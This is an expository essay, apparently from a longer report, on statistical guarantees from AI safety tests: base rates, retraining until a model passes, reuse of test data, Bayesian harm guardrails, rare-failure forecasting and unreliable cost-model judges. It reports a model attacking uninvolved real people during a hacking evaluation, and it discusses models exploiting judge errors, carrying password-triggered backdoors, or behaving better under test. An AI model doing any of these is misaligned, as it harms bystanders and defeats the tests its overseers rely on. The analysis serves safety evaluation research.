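The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a similar example, in which 90% of models are misaligned and the test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. A model that passes then has a 50% chance of being aligned. If 99% of models are misaligned and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, the chance is 2%.

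A developer can limit the share of unsafe models without knowing the base rate if the procedure seldom refuses to return one. If it returns a model in a share r of runs, then

Pr( unsafe, given that a model was returned ) ≤ δ / r

In the table r is 12.5%, so this bound is 40%, close to the true value of 36%. When Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times with δ at 10%, every run returned a model. If the runs were independent, r is at least 90% with 95% confidence, so at most about 11% of returned models would be unsafe. For a procedure that returns a model this often, the difference between δ and the chance that a returned model is unsafe hardly matters.

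The table also assumes the worst case, because unsafe candidates pass about 5% of the time only if their violation rate is barely over the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 1% and the test requires 299 situations without a violation. A candidate with a violation rate of 1% passes about 5% of the time, but one with a rate of 2% passes only 0.24% of the time. If all 900 unsafe candidates had a rate of 2%, about two would pass, and under 3% of the returned models would be unsafe.

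### Trying again until a candidate passes

After a refusal, a developer may want to train another candidate. If a developer tests twenty unsafe candidates, each on fresh data with δ at 5%, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

With the mixture of candidates in the table, a developer who retrains until a model passes will need eight runs on average. The model that passes has a 36% chance of being unsafe, the same as one that passed on the first attempt. The Alignment Forum post uses this to defend discarding failed models and retraining. It argues that the developer is sampling at random from the models that pass, so a pass is as informative as before. But the chance that the process ends with an unsafe model rises from 4.5% with one attempt to 8.4% with up to two, so a developer who promised 5% breaks that promise by allowing a second attempt. The chance reaches 27%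 with up to ten attempts and 36% with no limit.

This calculation assumes that attempts are independent. A commenter on the post expects them to be correlated, because alignment may be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. If so, a model that passes after earlier candidates failed is more likely to be unsafe than one that passes on the first attempt. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer's method always produces safe candidates and a 90% chance that it always produces unsafe ones. With the same test as before, a model that passes on the first attempt has a 36% chance of being unsafe. The chance rises to 73% if the model passes after one failed candidate, and to 93% if it passes after two. Anyone judging the final model therefore needs to know how many candidates failed before it.

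The simplest way to keep the original guarantee is to fix the number of attempts in advance and divide δ among them, as in the insulin experiment. With twenty attempts at 0.25% each and a tolerance of 1%, each candidate must pass 597 situations without a violation instead of 299. A developer who cannot fix the number can give each successive attempt a smaller share of δ, as in Wu and colleagues' work on repeated updates.

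### Testing again on the same data

Developers often fix a failed model and run it through the same test. The new candidate may then depend on the test data. Thomas and colleagues split their data to prevent this dependence.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing a test set can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 features of pure noise and a random yes/no label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. They kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. It scored over 63% on the held-out set. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of only 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 examples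 at 95% confidence, so a developer who trusted it would have concluded that the classifier's true accuracy was at least 62%, which is about 12 points too high.

How much the guarantee weakens depends on how much the developer learns from each test. Suppose the earlier results could have taken M different forms. For each form, the developer would have built one particular candidate next, and if that candidate is unsafe, it passes with probability at most δ. The chance that the next candidate is unsafe and passes is therefore at most M × δ.

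If the developer learns only that a candidate failed, and stops at the first pass, the only possible history before each attempt is a series of failed candidates. M is then 1, and twenty attempts on the same data have a combined failure probability of at most 20 × δ, no worse than the bound for fresh data. Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate method generalises this by answering yes/no questions about the held-out data until it has given a fixed number of "yes" answers.

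More detailed feedback means the next candidate must be tested in more situations. If the developer sees how many violations the first candidate committed in 1,000 situations, M is 1,001. Keeping the second candidate's failure probability at 5% then takes 986 situations without a violation, instead of 299. If the developer reads the failed prompts and trains on them, M is so large that the bound is useless. An outside tester who keeps the prompts secret and reports only "pass" or "fail" would avoid most of this problem.

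Dwork and colleagues also offer a reusable test called Thresholdout, which builds on their earlier work in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). For each question, it compares the average on the training data with the average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. Otherwise it returns the held-out average with random noise added, and it stops after a set number of such answers. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false result. When 20 of the features did carry information about the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

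Those experiments used less noise than the proof requires. The theorem needs about 4.5 million held-out examples to answer twenty questions to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, allowing for one case of overfitting. Twenty separate tests, each on fresh data, would need about 27,000 examples in total. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the constants in their proof for direct use, but a developer who wants a proven guarantee for a few attempts should collect fresh data.

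### The frequentist defence

Statisticians who use confidence intervals accept the same limitation. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples, but the method doesn't give the probability that any one interval contains it. A drug trial at the 5% significance level limits how often an ineffective drug appears to work, but not the share of drugs passing the trial that are ineffective. A developer can argue that if society accepts this kind of assurance for medicines, it should accept it for AI models.

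The argument holds even if each experiment is run only once. A regulator who reviews a thousand different drugs, each with one trial, still benefits from a low error rate. Similarly, if a thousand developers each train one model with δ at 5%, the expected number of unsafe models returned is at most 50.

The proof behind the safety test holds for any fixed candidate model, so only the test data need to vary, and nobody has to imagine repeating the training run. The developer can therefore say that if this particular model were unsafe, it would have failed a test like this at least 95% of the time. This is useful evidence about the model, but it is not the probability that the model is unsafe.

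Calculating the probability that the model in hand is unsafe requires a base rate. In the example, safe candidates are 16 times as likely to pass as unsafe ones (80% against 5%), so a pass divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 16. A sceptic who started at 90% ends at 36%, while an optimist who started at 10% ends at 0.7%. Passing a second test on fresh data divides the odds by 16 again and brings the sceptic down to 3.4%. The second test needs another 299 test situations but no more training, so when tests are easy to run, more testing is usually the best response to doubts about a single model.

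The comparison with medicine is weaker in two ways. Regulators have seen many drugs fail and can estimate a base rate, whereas the developer of a new kind of model has few comparable cases. Doctors can also stop prescribing a drug that turns out to be harmful, but if one unsafe model could do irreversible damage, a low error rate across a thousand developers is not very reassuring.

### A Bayesian bound on each action

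A Bayesian starts with explicit degrees of belief and can therefore assign a probability to a single case. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to check individual actions. Just before an AI system acts, a guardrail computes an upper bound on the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

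The calculation uses a list of theories about how the world works. Each theory has a prior weight, which Bayes' rule updates as data arrive, and each gives a probability that the proposed action will cause harm. A weighted average of these probabilities could be too low if the true theory has little weight. The guardrail therefore takes the highest probability of harm among the theories that are still plausible. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all theories with more weight.

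Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Current weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 1% |
| C | 5% | 40% |

The weighted average is 2.3%. With α at 10%, only A and B are plausible and the bound is 1%. With α at 1%, C is also plausible and the bound is 40%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is never below the true probability of harm, for any action and any amount of data. The data need not be independent or come from a fixed distribution.

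The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's weight. If the true theory generates the data, this number does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare the number to a share price. If the price had a better than 5% chance of rising twentyfold, an investor could expect to profit by buying and waiting for that rise. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight always stays above α, and the theory remains on the list of plausible theories.

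There is a simpler theorem for independent data from one distribution. With enough data, the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability gives a safe bound, but the theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

### Frequentist and Bayesian guarantees compared

The guardrail gives a bound for one particular action, but the δ in the oracle's theorem is still a probability over the datasets that might have been observed. The assurance that the bound is correct therefore has the same form as that behind a safety test. A developer who wanted a purely Bayesian answer would use the 2.3% average, and would have to trust the prior completely.

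The oracle does avoid the problem of repeated attempts. Thomas and colleagues object to constraints on belief because a search through many models can find one that looks safe by luck. The oracle's bound can fail only if the true theory drops off the list, and a single δ bounds the probability of that event across all actions and times, so an agent can propose a thousand actions without raising the failure probability.

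Spreading the prior over more theories requires a lower α. With 1,024 equally weighted theories and δ at 5%, α must be below 5%/1,024, or about 0.005%. A developer would get the same number by dividing δ among 1,024 tests. A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it also means the guardrail must account for very unlikely theories.

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated game with 1,024 possible theories. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold. With a very low α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare, but the agent earned little reward. With α near 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the weighted average. The theorem guarantees nothing in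 this game once α exceeds about 0.1%, so the settings that let the agent earn much reward were probably outside the guarantee.

A limit on the risk from each action also allows the total risk to build up over many actions. Bengio and colleagues note that a 10% chance of harm on every turn amounts to a 93% chance of harm at least once in 25 turns.

In this game, the researchers put the true theory on the list. Nobody can write a list that is sure to include a complete and correct theory of the real world. If the true theory is missing, independent data will favour the theories closest to it overall, and those may be wrong about a rare harm. The open problems Bengio and colleagues list include the need for a complete theory, the difficulty of computing the weights, and the errors that neural networks would introduce.

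One suggestion is that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help limit excessive caution. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes further optimisation risky. The paper proves that the agent's own optimising will not cause any given simple event until a mentor has caused it, but leaves computable versions to future work.

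### Estimating the base rate from theory

If a developer could show that training rarely produces dangerous models in the first place, a passed test would be far more reassuring. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to prove this for a system that only makes predictions and whose training never rewards it for their effects on the world. Their theorem is

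Pr( training produces a dangerous predictor ) ≤ C × R

A predictor is dangerous if it would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much, even with a guardrail that uses the predictor's own estimates of harm. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share by.

They argue that R is tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors. For example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users before severe harm resulted. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the theorem does not assume independence, and the share could be vastly larger if the errors had a common cause. For instance, a predictor that had learned one wrong rule about vulnerable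 users might make most of these errors together.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training loss, but failing to find them would not prove the claim. For now, a developer cannot use the theorem to replace the sceptic's 90% or the optimist's 10% with a calculated base rate.

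## How rare a harm the data can rule out

Nobody can yet calculate how often training produces dangerous models, so a developer's confidence that a finished model is safe depends mainly on testing it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, even a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures every day.

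### Counting tests without a failure

The calculation that gave 299 answers for the chatbot filter works for any finished model and any tolerance. A model with a violation rate of ε passes n independent tests with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and a worse model is even less likely to pass. Bringing this probability down to δ requires

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − ε)

For small ε the denominator is almost exactly ε, so with δ at 5% the developer needs about 3/ε tests.

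| Tolerance, ε | Clean tests needed, δ = 5% | Clean tests needed, δ = one in a million | With Hoeffding's inequality, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 132 | 150 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,375 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13,809 | about 1.5 million |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 13.8 million | about 1.5 trillion |

As before, lowering δ takes far fewer additional tests than lowering ε. Cutting δ by a factor of 50,000, from 5% to one in a million, takes less than five times as many tests, while cutting ε by the same factor takes about 50,000 times as many. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many tests because it allows for the largest variance that scores between 0 and 1 can have, whereas the scores of a model that rarely misbehaves hardly vary. The number of tests it requires grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

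Even a model within the tolerance may fail such a test. If it misbehaves in 0.5% of situations, it has a 22% chance of getting through 299 tests without a violation. To have a 95% chance of passing, it needs a violation rate of about 0.017%, nearly 60 times lower than the tolerance. A developer can decide in advance to accept a few violations, but this takes more tests. A result of three or fewer violations in 773 tests supports the same 1% limit, and the model with a rate of 0.5% then has about a 46% chance of passing.

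### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, such a computer would run for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

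They also asked whether engineers could extrapolate reliability from the progress of debugging. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If this trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and the program would have to run for about 340,000 years before the last one appeared. A developer who patches a chatbot after every failure faces the same difficulty, because each fault takes longer to find than the one before.

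Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If an observer starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for t hours without failing, there is only a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. By the same formula, a 95% chance requires a test 19 times as long as the period of use. To be more confident, an observer would have to start with strong beliefs about the system. Someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe that the system meets the requirement before the test begins.

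A good track record supports such beliefs only weakly. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n attempts, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten safe models from one training procedure would therefore justify about 92% confidence in the eleventh, and 18 would justify 95% confidence in the next. The calculation also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when each generation is larger and more capable.

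In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the formula for clean tests to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

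A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, objected to the assumption of only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. But a fleet that large would have to be in ordinary use, so the public would bear the risk that the test was supposed to rule out. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026, but it drove them after launching its service. That is about 80% of the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. In the same discussion, Strigini points out that the calculation assumes no change in the system or in the way people use it. If a company updates its software along the way, the miles driven before the update are evidence about a different system.

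### What is easier about testing language models

Butler and Finelli noted that the million-year test would take only 1.3 years if a system made one decision a day and engineers could test each decision in a tenth of a second. They thought this would be little help for flight computers, which make about ten decisions a second.

Testing a chatbot for a harm that occurs once in a million answers is affordable when the answers are short. Many copies can answer test prompts at once, and at $10 per million tokens, 3 million answers of 500 tokens each would cost $15,000. Finding 3 million independent and realistic prompts may be harder than paying for the answers. For an agent that works on each task for a day, the same test would occupy about 8,200 copies for a year.

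Someone also has to judge the results. If an automatic classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, it will raise about 3,000 false alarms in 3 million tests, and people will have to check them to find out whether the model passed. A tolerance of one in a billion requires a thousand times as many tests, which would produce about 3 million false alarms.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

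Jones and colleagues try to predict rare failures from far fewer prompts. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a particular bad behaviour. One harmless answer reveals little about a prompt, but the elicitation probability distinguishes a prompt that elicits the behaviour one time in a thousand from one that elicits it one time in a billion. If the behaviour is writing a specific harmful sentence, they calculate this probability from the probabilities the model assigns to the words. For broader kinds of harm, they have to sample many answers to each prompt.

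They then study how the highest elicitation probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. They extend the line to forecast the highest probabilities for a larger number of prompts.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The top 1% each have an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and for the worst prompt p is one in 10,000. As the share of prompts falls tenfold, from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If −ln p keeps falling by a third with each tenfold drop, it reaches 4.1 after two more. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore an elicitation probability of about 1.7%, compared with 0.01% for the worst prompt tested.

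Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to forecast the risk from the worst of up to 90,000 such prompts. Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 86% were when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. Their method extrapolated from only the riskiest prompts in each sample and underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all of them.

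Underestimating 34% of the time is reasonable for a forecast, but an upper confidence bound with δ at 5% can be too low at most 5% of the time, so the method does not provide such a bound. Jones and colleagues list measures of uncertainty as a future improvement. They also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. They expect the method to work for billions of prompts, but have only tested forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had sampled.

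The greatest weakness is probably that the most dangerous prompts may not follow the same trend as the rest. If a secret password makes a model misbehave every time but appears in only one prompt in ten million, the ten riskiest prompts in a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly not contain it.

### Searching for harmful answers

A developer can also make harmful answers more common in the test and correct for this afterwards, using the same importance weighting as for the insulin records. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this for one fixed prompt, with a second model writing the answers. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), the researchers make this second model by altering the tested model's internal activations so that it becomes unsafe.

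Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer one time in a million and the unsafe version gives it half the time. About 50 of 100 answers sampled from the unsafe version will be harmful. Each of those gets a weight of two in a million (one in a million divided by a half), and harmless answers count as zero, so the average over all 100 is about one in a million, which is the original model's rate. Estimating that rate by sampling from the original model would take millions of answers.

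The estimate is correct on average but can be far too low in a typical test. Suppose there is a second kind of harmful answer that the original model gives one time in 100,000 and the unsafe version gives one time in a million. A sample of 100 will almost certainly miss it, so the estimate will be one in a million when the true rate is eleven in a million. In the rare sample that includes it, its weight of 10 will make the estimate far too high, and these overestimates bring the average up to the true rate.

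Also sampling answers from the original model would protect against this, but ruling out with 95% confidence a one-in-a-million harm that the unsafe version never produces would take about 3 million answers. Steering therefore saves tests only for the kinds of harm that the unsafe version can produce. Without a proof that it can produce them all, a guarantee takes as many tests as before.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without using a second one, and periodically move their sampling budget to the partial answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event. Those partial answers are hard to identify. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) observes that the ideal score for a partial answer is its true chance of ending in the event, but calculating that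 chance is as hard as the original problem. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

The same kind of search can help reduce rare harms. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces it, so progress slows as bad answers become rare. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) presents RePULSe, a method that trains a second model to find low-reward answers and then makes the first model less likely to give them.

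Zhao and colleagues tested RePULSe in a toy experiment with two-token answers, where they could calculate the total probability of a bad answer. RePULSe reduced that probability much further than ordinary training did, with almost the same average reward. With models of 135 million and one billion parameters, it gave a better trade-off between average reward and bad answers, which they defined as answers with a reward below a threshold.

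RePULSe does not bound the harm that remains. For the larger model, Zhao and colleagues tested each trained version on 10,000 answers, so even finding no bad answers would have shown only that the rate of bad answers was below about 0.03%, assuming independent answers. A developer also shouldn't use the same second model to estimate the remaining harm, because training has already suppressed the bad answers that model can find, and those left are disproportionately ones it misses.

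### Harms that must not happen even once

Some harms are so severe that a developer can't wait for them to happen to measure their rate. The developer has to measure a precursor instead, an event that comes before the harm. For example, the developer can count how often a chatbot writes dangerous instructions in a closed test, or how often an agent tries to steal from a simulated bank, without anyone being harmed.

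Traffic data show how useful precursors can be. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles would be enough to compare injury rates, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths on American roads. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles. Waymo's own figures for 220.6 million miles imply that its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 50 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

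That is strong evidence about serious crashes as a group but much weaker evidence about deaths. At the average American rate, the same distance would produce only 2.4 deaths, too few for a precise comparison. The large drop in serious crashes would imply an equally large drop in deaths only if serious crashes were as deadly with a computer driving as with a person. They might be deadlier, because a driverless car could avoid most human mistakes but still have rare, unusually deadly failures of its own.

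A developer can sometimes use precursors to guarantee that a harm is rare. If a harm can happen only after a certain precursor, its rate is the rate of the precursor multiplied by the share of precursors that lead to the harm. The developer can then show that the harm happens at most one time in a million by showing that both numbers are at most 0.1%. With a 2.5% chance of error allowed for each, this takes two sets of 3,688 clean tests instead of 3 million.

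However, the second set has to start from precursors like those that arise in use. If these arise at most one time in a thousand, collecting 3,688 of them would take at least 3.7 million ordinary tests. The developer would probably have to stage them instead, for example by starting an agent in a situation where it has already obtained a password it shouldn't have. The guarantee would then depend on the staged situations being representative of real ones, and on the harm never occurring without one of these precursors.

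Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards carries a similar risk. Two filters that each miss 1% of harmful answers would together miss 0.01% if their errors were independent. If half of each filter's misses are the same difficult answers, together they miss at least 0.5%. Littlewood and Strigini describe how versions of a program that separate teams wrote tended to fail on the same hard inputs. The developer therefore has to test the combined system, which again takes about 3/ε clean tests.

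They also warn against inferring reliability from stress tests. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will probably hold the normal load, but software fails because of particular combinations of events rather than too much of any one thing. The regular trends that Jones and colleagues found suggest that language models may be somewhat more predictable than ordinary software, at least for the measured behaviours.

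### Numerical limits in regulation

Safety engineers have long worked with numerical limits on failure. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, or about a 10% chance of at least one in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The requirement excludes software faults, so it does not require anyone to show that software meets this rate. The international standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also says that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

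The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to test high-risk AI systems against "probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to each system's purpose, but does not give numerical values for those thresholds.

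## Whether the safety test measures the harm that matters

A numerical threshold, in law or in a safety test, limits only what people chose to measure. The proof behind the safety test shows that the behavioural measure, g, is probably within its limit for situations like those in the test. A model can pass and still do harm if g omits the harm or measures it badly, as when a model trained under a 5% tolerance gave harmful answers to 34% of prompts. A model can also pass because it behaves better in the test than in use.

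### Harms that nobody listed

Thomas and colleagues designed their framework for users who already know which harm they want to prevent, such as a doctor worried about low blood sugar. It does not cover behaviour the user never considered or try to give machines a sense of morality.

A chatbot could do many more kinds of harm, but testing for a long list of them takes little extra data. Dividing a δ of 5% among twenty kinds of harm requires 597 clean answers for a 1% limit, the same number as dividing it among twenty attempts. The developer can check the same answers for all twenty harms.

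Knowing what to put on the list is harder. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). A test that scored only whether the model completed its task would not have counted the attempt as a failure.

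A developer could instead use one broad measure, such as whether a reasonable person would object to the answer. To apply it to thousands of answers, the developer would need a model to judge harm, and such models make mistakes.

### Cost models that react to words

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts more to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical" than to an answer's meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the chatbot replies that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests a locksmith. In another, someone wants sensitive information from government databases, and the chatbot refuses because social engineering is dangerous and unethical. The cost model scored both replies as unsafe, although safety training is meant to produce refusals like the second.

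The paper warns that the opposite error can also occur, when harmful answers pass because they avoid the suspicious words. False alarms make the safety test harder to pass, which rules out good models but endangers no one, while missed harms let unsafe models through. Training against such a cost model could also teach a chatbot to change its vocabulary instead of its behaviour.

According to the paper, Safe RLHF's safe/unsafe labels do not reliably prevent such errors, because the comparisons between answers can outweigh the labels. Five answers to a prompt provide five labels but ten possible comparisons, and twenty answers provide twenty labels but 190 comparisons. How much this matters depends on the training objective, because a developer can give the labels more weight or repeat them with every comparison.

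The paper's own cost model rated both example replies safe and matched people's judgements about 92% of the time. But in its labels, any information that could help someone do harm is unsafe, whatever the user's reason for asking. Under that rule, a locksmith's training manual might be labelled unsafe. Another developer could reasonably choose a different rule, so the same chatbot might pass one test and fail the other.

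A judge's errors also limit what a safety test can prove:

share of harmful answers ≤ share that the judge flags + judge's error rate

Suppose a judge misjudges 8% of a model's answers and flags none of them in 299 tests. With 95% confidence, the judge would flag at most 1% of the model's answers, but up to 9% could be harmful if all the judge's errors were missed harms. More tests would lower the 1% limit but not the judge's error rate.

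For moderate tolerances, the simplest remedy is to have people judge the answers in the safety set. Reading 299 answers takes a few days at most. People make mistakes and disagree, but they are unlikely to make the same mistakes as the cost model that guided training. A tolerance of one in a million would require too many answers for people to read, so the developer would again have to rely on an automatic judge.

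### How optimisation finds a judge's errors

A judge that agrees with people 92% of the time on existing answers may do much worse on answers that a model has learned to write to get high scores from it. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies when a reward function's accuracy on its training data is enough to ensure that a model trained with it behaves well.

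In their set-up, a policy earns as much of a learned reward as possible. The reward model's average error on its training data, as a share of the range of true rewards, is at most ε. (This is not the ε used for the tolerance in a safety test.) They measure the policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy under the true reward and 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below a chosen level, L.

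Their example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can take many forms, and some will be rare in the data, such as text with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose one in 10,000 answers in the data looks like this. A reward model that scores every other answer correctly but gives these the highest possible reward would have an average error of at most 0.01% of the reward range. The best policy under that reward model answers every dangerous request with harmful text in this format.

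By the same reasoning, a data distribution is unsafe whenever some policy has a regret of at least L and its behaviour makes up less than ε of the data, because a reward model can be wrong about all of that behaviour without its average error exceeding ε.

Collecting more varied data does not always help. If 100 harmful styles of answer have nothing in common, at least one of them makes up 1% or less of the data, because their shares add up to at most 100%. Fluri and colleagues prove that every possible data distribution is unsafe if there are at least 1/ε bad policies whose behaviour does not overlap, so 100 styles are enough when ε is 1%.

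A sufficiently accurate reward model does guarantee low regret, provided that the data give every possible action some probability. But the accuracy required is extreme. Even in the most favourable case, their guarantee requires

ε < p × L / √2

where p is the probability of the rarest combination of prompt and answer in the data. If p is one in a billion and L is 10%, the average error must be below about 7 × 10⁻¹¹. They also show that no proof could relax their condition by more than a factor of √2.

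A similar impossibility result holds with RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, although the worst policy's behaviour then has to be even rarer in the data. The penalty also makes it possible to guarantee that the trained policy will do better than the reference model, if the reward model is accurate enough and the reference model leaves room for improvement. This guarantee helps only if the reference model was already reasonably safe.

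These results concern the worst case, so one bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory suggests, and they call their results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. They leave open how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause.

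The result still matters for safety tests that use the same cost model as training. If a chatbot has learned a harmful style that the cost model scores as safe, the safety test will score it as safe too. The confidence bound will be correct, because the chatbot's average score is in fact low. A second cost model would catch the problem only if it did not share the error, which is doubtful if it was trained on the same data. A person reading a few of the answers would notice the cat emojis immediately.

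### Certifying the judge

A developer can also prove a limit on the judge's own error rate, as in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. PAC-Bayes bounds hold for every judge in a large set at once, so the developer can use the same labelled examples to train the judge and to certify it, but the margin of error is wider for judges with longer descriptions.

A simplified version shows why the length matters. At most 2ᵇ different judges have a description of b bits. Dividing δ equally among them, as in the insulin experiment, and applying Hoeffding's inequality gives

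margin of error = √( ( ln(1/δ) + b × ln 2 ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of labelled examples. The paper's formula is tighter, but it also widens with b and narrows with n.

Each judge in the paper combines a fixed, ready-made safety model with a small add-on that adapts it to new data. Only the add-on counts towards b. LoRA, a standard kind of add-on, took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on the BeaverTails collection. Even for the smallest of these, with about 300,000 labelled examples, the simplified formula gives a margin of 96 percentage points, which is too wide for the certificate to be useful. The paper's most compact add-on, LoRA-GT, can take as few as 80 bits. Its margin is then 1 percentage point with 300,000 examples and 19 points with 792, the size of the smallest collection in the paper.

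With LoRA-GT, the certified error rates on BeaverTails were between 16.9% and 22.6%, depending on the judge, with 95% confidence. On held-out examples, the judges' error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher with LoRA-GT's compact add-ons than with LoRA. The paper covers five judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and four safety datasets. LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate in every case.

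When data are scarce, an ordinary held-out test may still be better. Suppose a judge with an 80-bit add-on is wrong about 10% of 792 examples. The paper's formula then limits its error rate to about 27%. If the developer instead trains on half the examples and sees the same 10% error on the other half, Hoeffding's inequality limits the rate to about 16%. Splitting the data is therefore better unless training on half of it makes the judge much worse. With hundreds of thousands of examples, the two approaches give similar limits.

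An error rate of 17% is far too high to support a tolerance of 1% or 5%. If a judge with that certificate flagged none of a model's answers, up to 17% of them could still be harmful. The certificate doesn't separate missed harms from false alarms, so the true share of harmful answers could be much lower, but the developer could not prove it. The certificate also relies on the human labels being correct.

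The certificate stops being valid when the answering model changes, so the developer would need new labelled answers to certify the judge again after every training run. But a developer with 792 correctly labelled answers from the new model has little need for a judge in the safety test, because if none of those answers is harmful, the labels alone show with 95% confidence that at most 0.4% of the model's answers are harmful.

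Certified judges are more useful after release, when they screen answers that nobody will label, as long as the developer does not train the model further to pass their screening.

### Corrupted test data

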